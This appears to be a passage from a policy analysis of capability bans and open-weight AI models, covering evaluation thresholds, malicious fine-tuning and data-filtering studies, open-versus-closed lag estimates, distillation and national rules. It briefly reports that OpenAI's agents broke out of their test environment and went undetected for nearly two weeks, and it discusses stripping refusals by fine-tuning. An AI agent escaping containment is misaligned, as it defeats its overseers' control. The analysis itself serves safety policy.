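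Whether a law bans uses or abilities affects what officials must prove. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited a list of practices since February 2025. For example, an employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The same software can be legal in another setting, so officials need evidence that someone sold or used it for a prohibited purpose, but they don't need to know everything the model can do. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

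A ban on using a capability can still work fairly well after a model's weights are published. An employer who downloads a model is as liable as one who pays for a service, and workers may notice and complain. The ban is much less useful against a criminal group that hides both its identity and its computers. It also doesn't stop the capability from existing, and Sanders, Casar and the signatories of the superintelligence statement want to stop that.

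### How a ban would work: the example of software flaws

Suppose a law prohibited AI that can find serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Security engineers call these flaws zero-days, because the software's maker has had zero days to fix them. Attackers and defenders search for them in the same way, but attackers use what they find to break in, while defenders repair it.

A competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, shows how much defenders could lose from the ban. In the final round of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, automated systems from seven teams searched widely used open-source programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The systems found 54 of these flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. The teams then began publishing their systems for anyone to use,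 as the organisers had intended.

A ban that defined the ability as "finding flaws" would cover the winning systems and many ordinary programming tools. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a much narrower description for its Critical level. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and develop working zero-day exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws), of all severity levels, in many well-protected real systems without human help. A ban limited to systems that write exploits would exempt tools that only search for flaws, but defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real and show how urgently it needs fixing.

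Published software flaws are a poor test of whether a model can find flaws, just as public text is a poor test of perplexity. Testers can plant new flaws, as DARPA did, but these may be easier to find than real ones. They can also use current software, but because nobody has found all its flaws, they can't tell what share the model missed. A mixture would be best. The tester would also have to specify the tools, running time and number of attempts, and, as with a perplexity limit, guard against developers training their models to fail.

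**Setting a pass mark.** Suppose the ban applies to any model that finds at least half of 200 planted flaws. A model that would find exactly half in the long run would score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of tests of this size, so chance makes a result near the line unreliable. If the legislature most wants to avoid missing a dangerous model, it should set the line below the level it fears and accept that it will ban some models that are not dangerous.

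The number of attempts matters even more. If a model has a probability p of finding a flaw in one attempt, and its attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts per flaw | Chance of success, if 2% per attempt | Chance of success, if 5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 50 | 64% | 92% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% |

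A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so its attempts are not fully independent and the true increase would be smaller. But someone searching for software flaws can often tell automatically when an attempt has worked, for instance because the program crashes. They can therefore run many attempts and keep the successes, so a model that fails the 50% test badly with one attempt could pass it easily with 50.

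If a model has a banned ability, the law could require the developer to stop training, delete the model or reduce the ability. It could also let the developer offer the ability only to approved defenders, roughly as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. That last option keeps much of the benefit, but it is a rule about access and works only if the model stays on the developer's servers. An open-weight developer cannot give its published model to hospitals and keep it from attackers, so it must either publish the ability or withhold the whole model.

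It is also hard to reduce a model's ability to find software flaws without making it worse at programming. A model that can understand a large program, notice what its author overlooked and test its own ideas will be good at finding flaws, and a good programmer needs the same skills. A developer could train the model to refuse requests that look like attacks, but the model would still have the ability.

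### What publication changes

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, says that the release of an open-weight model cannot be undone. Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025, and people often upload altered versions of other people's models. Removing the original page would not remove those versions or the copies on private computers.

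Testing errors matter more when a model's release is permanent. Suppose a test misses a banned ability in 3% of the models that have it, and developers submit 20 such models over several years. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Later testers can correct the mistake if the model is closed, but if it has been published, the ability is permanently available to anyone with the hardware to run it.

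Publishing a model's weights also leaves the developer unable to monitor copies that other people run. Even with the ability to monitor its own agents, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that they had broken out of their test environment in July, according to the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. If the same thing happened on a stranger's computer, the developer would have to learn about it from a victim, who might not know which model was responsible.

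People who hold a model's weights can remove its built-in refusals, whatever the licence says. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence prohibited. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it to an ordinary task, and standard evaluations often failed to reveal this.

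People who hold the weights can also make the model more capable by training it further, connecting it to a web browser or security software, and letting it work longer on each problem. The table above shows how much repeated attempts could matter. A company that sells access can limit how often a customer tries, and may notice someone running the same search thousands of times. Someone who has downloaded the model is limited only by the cost of hardware. DARPA's average cost of $152 per task would not deter a criminal who expected a large ransom.

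A score from before release is therefore closer to a minimum than to a maximum. Ivanov's estimate of how much open models gain after pretraining suggests that a model's abilities could rise considerably above that score over a few years. The original weights still set some practical limit. Nobody can turn a small laptop model into GPT-6 Astra with a few hours of extra training, and a holder with the resources for very large improvements could perhaps train a new model instead. A regulator would need to know how far a determined person could raise a model's abilities for much less than the cost of building one.

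Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against treating this as evidence of safety. It is some evidence about the safety of the models of that time, but many of those were probably too weak to do much harm, so it is weak evidence about the stronger ones that followed. They were also concerned that one company may publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A company's careful test protects the public only if the other developers of similar models also accept its result.

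### Testing for the worst case

Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, it tried to measure what others could do with them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at the company simulated an attacker with expert staff and plenty of computing power. They trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which had 117 billion parameters, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and called this malicious fine-tuning.

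For biology, the researchers trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they had it write and run code to solve capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a prepared computer system to find hidden text. They then compared the resulting models with closed models and other open-weight models.

The modified model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025 that OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold in both fields. The modified model may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models, but Wallace and colleagues concluded that it did not substantially advance the capabilities already publicly available. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

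A law could let testers use a set amount of compute, perhaps 1% of the model's original training compute, to make an open-weight model as dangerous as possible, and apply the ban to the version they produced. This would be a much better test than checking whether the published version refuses dangerous requests. It would also give a workable meaning to "can easily be modified" in the first Sanders-Casar definition, because developers would know in advance how much modification counted as easy.

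However, Wallace and colleagues could use only the methods available in August 2025. Anyone can still download gpt-oss-120b and apply methods from 2026 or later, so the researchers' estimate becomes less reliable each year. A law that relied on such tests should therefore require a generous margin below the banned level. OpenAI, which ran the study, knew the model better than outsiders could, but it also had a strong interest in the result because it wanted to release the model. An independent team should repeat such a test before a government relies on it.

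The comparison with existing open models causes a different problem. A company can reasonably ask how much danger its own release would add, but small increases add up. Suppose developers approve each new model because it is only 10% more capable at a dangerous task than the best open model already available. After eight such releases, open-weight models would be more than twice as capable at that task, though no single developer would have made a large difference. A capability ban therefore also needs a fixed level. OpenAI's study also compared its model with the High threshold, but OpenAI set that threshold and can change it.

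### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If people can undo a model's refusal training, a developer might instead keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they removed documents that might help someone create a biological threat.

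The filter first flagged documents containing terms from a list, then used a small language model to select the ones dangerous enough to remove. This added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The filtered models did little better than guessing on the hardest multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through further training, for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This was more than ten times as much training as protections added after pretraining could withstand.

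Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. By the standard formula, the extra training took 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the speed assumed earlier, the 16 H100s that the MIRI agreement would let anyone keep could perform them in about a quarter of an hour. An attacker would probably have more trouble collecting the text than paying for the computation. Collecting it would be a real obstacle for a lone amateur but a much smaller one for a government laboratory.

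Filtering also failed to stop the models from using dangerous information that testers placed in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine could read some of what its developer had left out of the training data. Filtering therefore gives little protection against information that is easy to find online, but a model that never learned rare or scattered information will be considerably less helpful to someone looking for it.

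In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (January 2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens from the training text instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They trained models with up to about 1.8 billion parameters. For the same reduction in medical skill, removing tokens damaged other abilities less than removing documents did, and it worked better as the models became larger. The largest filtered models were about as good at medical text as unfiltered models trained with 7,000 times less compute.

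The trend with size is encouraging because a method that works only on small models would be of little use at the frontier. But 1.8 billion parameters is less than 0.3% of DeepSeek-V3's total, and neither experiment shows what would happen with a frontier model that can reason for hours and look things up. A model that knows ordinary biology well might work out some of the missing steps. Protection that holds against one year's training methods could also fail against the next year's, and the weights would still be public.

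Filtering also affects only the filtered model. Anyone who wants the missing knowledge could download an unfiltered model, if a developer has published one that is good enough, or train the filtered model on its answers. A single developer that filters its data therefore avoids adding to the danger, but only a rule that covered nearly every publisher could keep a kind of knowledge out of open-weight models. Even that rule would not affect older models that people have already downloaded.

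Filtering is most promising for bans on narrow knowledge, such as how to make a particular kind of biological weapon. A few specialised texts contain much of that knowledge, and most chatbot users will never miss it. Filtering would still make the model somewhat less useful to scientists who develop vaccines or study diseases, since their work overlaps with the dangerous material. They could use a closed model whose provider checks who its customers are.

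Filtering seems much less able to support a ban on finding software flaws. The relevant texts include code, bug reports, security manuals and descriptions of repairs. A developer that removed them all would probably produce a model that programs poorly, and one that removed only the descriptions of attacks would leave most of the skill in place. The ability to deceive people, another item on the Sanders-Casar list, is even less tied to particular texts, because novels and histories are full of deception.

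Developers could not prevent superintelligence by removing a separate body of text from the training data. A system would meet the definition by becoming very good at most kinds of intellectual work, which is what developers train models to do. They would have to stop training before the model became too capable, so regulators would again need compute caps, perplexity limits or repeated tests during training.

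For a narrow ban, data filtering can be checked before training begins, which is an advantage over any test of a finished model. An inspector could examine the filter and a sample of the remaining text, much as with a perplexity forecast. The developer would have to show that it trained the model on that same data, and the inspector would have to keep the list of removed documents secret because it would help anyone trying to build a weapon.

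## How soon open models reach a restricted level

A limit on the leading companies delays a capability only until someone else reaches it. In 2026 several groups measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and their results ranged from about two to seven months. The leading companies were advancing throughout, so these results do not directly show how long open models would take to reach a level where those companies had stopped.

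### The lag on general benchmarks

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research group Epoch AI, compares models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, and the difference in score averaged 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

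"Not significantly better" is a generous standard. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The six-month figure is closer to a best guess, but the shorter one suits a regulator who wants to know how early an open model could plausibly have reached a dangerous level.

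A more recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

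Lags measured on the day an open model is released can understate how long open models take to reach a restricted level. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind at its release in July 2024, but according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*, open models took about 16 months to match the first GPT-4. Both figures can be right, because Raschka counts from the most recent closed model that Llama matched. Judging by the dates, that was GPT-4o, released in May 2024. If regulators had stopped the leading developers at GPT-4's level in March 2023, the relevant delay would have been the 16 months.

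All these measurements also start from a closed model's public release. Ergo matched Fable in December, about six months after Fable's release but more than nine months after Anthropic had Mythos, the model behind Fable. The longer period matters for a limit on training or internal use, because such a limit would apply before the model's release.

### The lag in hacking ability

Cybersecurity is the dangerous skill that researchers have compared most often. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 the same month for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). In April, The Decoder had reported a study by Lyptus Research in *AI offensive cyber capabilities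 are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The newest estimate, in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers GLM-5.3.

| Source | Open-weight model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models in general | 291 tasks | 5.7 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
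| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated attack on a company network | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cybersecurity benchmarks | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cybersecurity index | 6 to 7 months |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each short task. The simulated attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for it. The open models did worse on this exercise, but AISI treats the result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no active defenders, so the results are limited evidence about attacks on well-protected companies.

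AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed on its tests. Barry's later result suggests the gap may have widened again, although he used a different index.

The lag might also be longer for the largest recent improvements. Two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps AISI has seen since it began testing. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat them. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* describes tests by the security company Semgrep in which GLM-5.2 was slightly better than Claude at detecting one common kind of software flaw. But Semgrep's co-founder Drew Dennison said no open-weight model came close to Mythos at turning a suspected flaw into a working attack. CAISI's results on a benchmark of that skill support him.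 GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%.

Anthropic expects many other companies to develop Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, according to SC Media. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched the newer Fable 5.1 on Raschka's general index, but this does not show that it can write attacks as well as Mythos.

### Why the gap may be larger in real use

Training a model on material that resembles a public benchmark raises its score more than its usefulness. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to improve public scores. It therefore thinks its four-month figure may be too low.

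In CAISI's tests of programming ability, GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On an unpublished test that CAISI wrote, in which models translate a program into another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. One private test is not enough to correct every published estimate of the lag, and GLM-5.2 may simply be weak at translating programs.

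Easy tests can also hide a gap. GLM-5.2 scored 99% on a set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so the test could barely show whether one was better. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark reflects the time when it was made, so models from different years shouldn't be compared on one fixed set. The paper says that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, even though it was only 130 days behind on Raschka's index. It considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the tasks that paying customers give to Anthropic's models.

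Harder or less familiar tests tend to show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In November, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its main index so that developers could not train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. On the rebuilt index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65.

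But open models may be more dangerous than their scores suggest, because AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from them and because they are cheap to run. A full attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Lyptus measured how much a larger token budget can help. With two million tokens per task, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half of the tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours. With ten million, that task length rose to 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that it had been doubling every 5.7 months, so using five times as many tokens was worth about ten months of progress. If open models benefit similarly, a patient attacker could make up for a lag of six months by paying for longer runs. Users of closed models can do the same, so longer runs don't close the gap between open and closed models. But an open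 model can still reach a capability threshold, and be used to cause harm, while better closed models exist.

### How a compute cap erodes

How long a compute cap holds depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose a capability needs F times more compute than the cap allows, and the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it needs F / gᵗ times the cap, so it fits under the cap after:

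t = ln F / ln g

The MIRI agreement, for example, caps training at 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V4-Pro, almost ten times as much. The table shows how soon developers could match V4-Pro within the cap, and how soon they could reach a level that needs 100 times the cap.

| Fall in required compute each year (g) | Source of the estimate | If the level needs 10 times the cap | If it needs 100 times the cap |
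|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 | Scher, 2025, median | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 | Scher, 2025, weighted average | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues studied how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. They found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months. This measure mostly leaves out gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues, uses an early form of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a benchmark index that includes those gains, so its estimate should be higher.

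The two highest estimates come from one analysis by Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI agreement. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he used models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how fast the least compute used to reach each level of capability fell. The rates varied widely between levels, with a median of 16× per year and an average, weighted toward the levels he trusted most, of 60× per year. Scher presented this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

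Part of the disagreement comes from poor data. In Epoch AI's table, xAI's Grok 4 and a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 came out 16 days apart in July 2025 and scored within two points of each other. Yet the table lists about 100 times as much training compute for Grok 4, a figure that Epoch marks as speculative. When models with similar scores differ this much in compute in the same month, the trend depends heavily on which models a researcher compares.

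The estimates also measure different things. Scher measures how little compute followers need to reach a level that someone has already reached. Followers know that the level is attainable, and they may train on outputs from the larger models that reached it first. His figures are therefore more relevant to a cap that binds only the leading American companies. Under a worldwide cap, nobody could train new large models to learn from, although the existing ones would remain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many past efficiency gains depended on scale and were much smaller for small models. A worldwide cap might therefore erode more slowly than even the estimate of 3 implies, unless AI systems speed up the search for better methods.

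Regulators would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year to keep up if g = 3, and halve it every three months if g = 16.

### If the leaders stop at a fixed score

A limit on measured ability does not erode in this way, but developers outside it can still catch up. Suppose closed developers agree to stop at a fixed score on Epoch's index when open models are 5 points behind and gaining 15 points a year. That rate is close to the observed one, since open models gained about 18 points in the 16 months between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.6. The next table shows when open models would reach the limit from 5 points behind, and from 8 points behind, the gap Epoch measured in early 2026.

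| Pace of open models after the stop | From 5 points behind | From 8 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| Full (15 points a year) | 4 months | 6 months |
| Half | 8 months | 13 months |
| Quarter | 16 months | 26 months |

People who argue that open release defeats staged restrictions usually assume the top row. The AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up fits the half-speed row better, at least when the starting gap is 8 points.

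However, the lower rows assume that open developers would lose the leaders' help as soon as the leaders stopped. If the closed models stayed on sale, open developers could still learn from their answers, though less so as the gap closed. If half of the current pace comes from this help, and the help is proportional to the gap, open models would cover the 5 points in about five and a half months, compared with eight months if the help ended at once. The next 5 points, beyond the limit, would take eight months because nobody would be ahead to learn from.

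A stop by the leading developers may do more to delay models beyond the limit than to keep others from reaching it. The delay would be useful if the limit were well below the dangerous level, but much less useful if the limit were just below it, or if open models could do serious harm at the limit itself.

### How much Chinese developers owe to distillation

Distillation is the best-documented way that followers learn from leaders. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of creating about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign.

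On 8 September the National Security Agency and other American agencies also accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models. On 30 September OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The article also describes a report in The Information, based on unnamed sources, that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train new models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody has published account records or training data that would confirm this.

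Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. Tian calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Chinese officials have also defended distillation as standard practice. In July, they told American officials that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

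Some evidence of distillation comes from sources other than the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company and government documents, and The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports that distillation from American models has spread from universities into mainstream industry. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* describes a 2024 study at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to train a model from Alibaba. The documents show that the practice is common in China, but they mostly concern smaller, cheaper models for particular jobs and do not show how much of Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability came from distillation.

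If each of the 16 million exchanges in the February campaigns contained 2,000 tokens, together they would provide 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. That could not replace pretraining, but it could be very valuable in post-training, where developers use far fewer examples and good answers to hard problems are expensive to produce. The Straits Times likewise says that distillation can preserve selected skills but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing.

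According to Mediafax, the U.S. government believes distillation significantly helped narrow the gap, while Chinese industry sources also credit better algorithms and model designs. Both can be true, and nobody has separated the two effects. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector.

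Anthropic says its newer defences have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%. This partly tests whether Chinese models depend heavily on distillation. If they do, they should fall further behind over the next few releases. But sources told The Information that the Chinese companies responded by turning to OpenAI's models, which they found less well defended. Chinese companies also lost access to some of their chips at about the same time, so it would be unclear which change had caused a longer lag.

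### Published research, theft and chips

Followers also learn from research, and sometimes just from seeing that something works. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. DeepSeek matched it 130 days later with R1 and published its own method. If the leaders stopped, followers would have fewer such demonstrations to learn from. But DeepSeek and other open developers would presumably keep publishing and learning from each other.

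Theft would shorten the lag much more abruptly, because stolen weights would give the thief the leader's current ability at once. Stein-Perlman worries about stolen research, which would help only a thief with enough chips to use it.

Limited access to advanced chips is probably the strongest reason to expect slower progress from Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai postponed releases because it had less access to these chips after the United States tightened rules on renting them from data centres elsewhere in Asia. DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. According to the article's peak figures, Nvidia's newest chip can perform about 25 times as many operations per second as Huawei's next one when running models.

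Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag could grow from 3–6 months to about 9, but when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro that same month, there were reports that the gap was narrowing. Efficiency gains also help companies that are short of chips. Epoch AI's rough estimate of GPT-5's training compute is almost seven times the compute used to train DeepSeek V4-Pro. A developer limited to the hardware DeepSeek used for V4-Pro could make up a factor of seven in about 21 months if efficiency triples each year (g = 3), or 13 months if it grows sixfold each year (g = 6).

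A chip shortage would not slow every open-weight developer. Amazon, which published Ergo on 1 December, has some of the world's largest data centres. An American law could cover Amazon, but a voluntary agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would not.

### Waiting periods compared with the lag

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as some of the shorter lags. The next table shows how many days of lead a company would have left if the wait delayed it by the full number of days and its followers kept their pace. A company that trained two much more capable models in succession would have to wait twice. Negative numbers mean that the followers would have overtaken the company.

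| Measured lag | One 60-day wait | One 90-day wait | Two 60-day waits | Two 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days (Raschka, December) | 33 | 3 | −27 | −87 |
| 4 months (Epoch AI) | 60 | 30 | 0 | −60 |
| 6 months (Epoch AI, stricter test) | 120 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| 7 months (Barry, upper figure) | 150 | 120 | 90 | 30 |

This is close to the worst case for the company, because its researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research s times as fast, a wait of w days sets the company back w × (1 − 1/s) days. At s = 1.3, one 90-day wait sets it back about 21 days, and two set it back about 42. Two waits set it back 90 days at s = 2 and 162 days at s = 10.

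METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a wait still sets progress back by well under its full length. By METR's figures, the company's use of AI as a whole makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, so a single new model presumably adds less. Even at s = 1.8, a 90-day wait would set progress back by only 40 days. The setback will approach the full 90 days if AI systems take over nearly all of the research.

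Waits also slow a company less when they overlap with work it would have to do anyway, such as safety tests and security improvements, which take weeks. If the company has already begun pretraining its next model on a fixed plan, that run may occupy most of its chips for months, with or without a newer model to suggest improvements. Two waits would rarely come back to back, since the second begins only when the company finishes another much more capable model. A wait slows the company most when the new model could have redesigned a training run that was about to start.

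The wait can also help followers. If a company sells access to a new model while waiting to use it for its own research, developers abroad could train on the model's answers from the first day of sales.

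## Why laws and companies leave open release outside the limits

A limit on the leading companies would last longer if it also applied to developers who publish their weights, but few rules cover them. One American rule exempted published weights altogether, and officials reportedly left them out of another. The European Union exempts open models, except for the most powerful ones. California makes no exception for open release, but its threshold is too high to cover most open-weight models.

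### What four rules require

| Rule | Where it applies | Treatment of published weights | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rule, January 2025 | Above 10²⁶ training operations | Exempt | None over published weights |
| EU AI Act | All general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ | Exempt from some paperwork, but not from the extra duties | Yes, within the EU |
| California's frontier AI law | Above 10²⁶ | Same as closed weights | None |
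| US pre-release review, 2026 | Models that the National Security Agency selects | Reportedly excluded | None, since it is voluntary |

The export rule came from the Commerce Department in the last days of the Biden administration. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight AI models". Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most countries. Three clauses narrowed the control:

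- It did not cover weights that a developer had published, meaning that anyone could obtain them and pass them on.
- It did not cover a closed model that was less powerful than the best published one.
- It did not cover a model built by further training a published one, if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the original total, whichever was higher.

The department included the first clause because it judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being. The second clause made the whole control depend on the open-weight lag. With a lag of four to six months, a closed model would have needed a licence for only about half a year after release. The third clause was also generous, since 10²⁵ operations is about three times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

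The exemption mattered mainly for future models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of the time, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, well below the threshold. The rule never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration began to rescind it and told officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) notes that Nvidia, whose chips the rule also restricted, had opposed it. The department promised a replacement but gave no date or details, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

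The EU's AI Act requires less documentation from developers of open models. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements if they publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, but its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences with such conditions.

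The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must then reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including with simulated attacks. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. If the weights have been published, such an order could remove them from European hosting sites but not from private computers.

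Llama 3.1 405B is far above the threshold, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a much newer and stronger model, falls just below it if Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute is right. The Commission can still classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has to decide this itself instead of relying on the presumption.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers open weights because it defines deployment as making a model available to others for purposes such as use, modification or copying. The developer must publish a report on the model before or at release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. But the state cannot block a release, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro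 with about a tenth of the compute at which the law begins to apply. An American company such as Meta or Amazon is therefore much more likely to have to comply than DeepSeek is.

President Trump began the 2026 federal review with an executive order signed on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing or clearance requirement for developing or publishing models, and Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that it does not define a standard for which models it covers.

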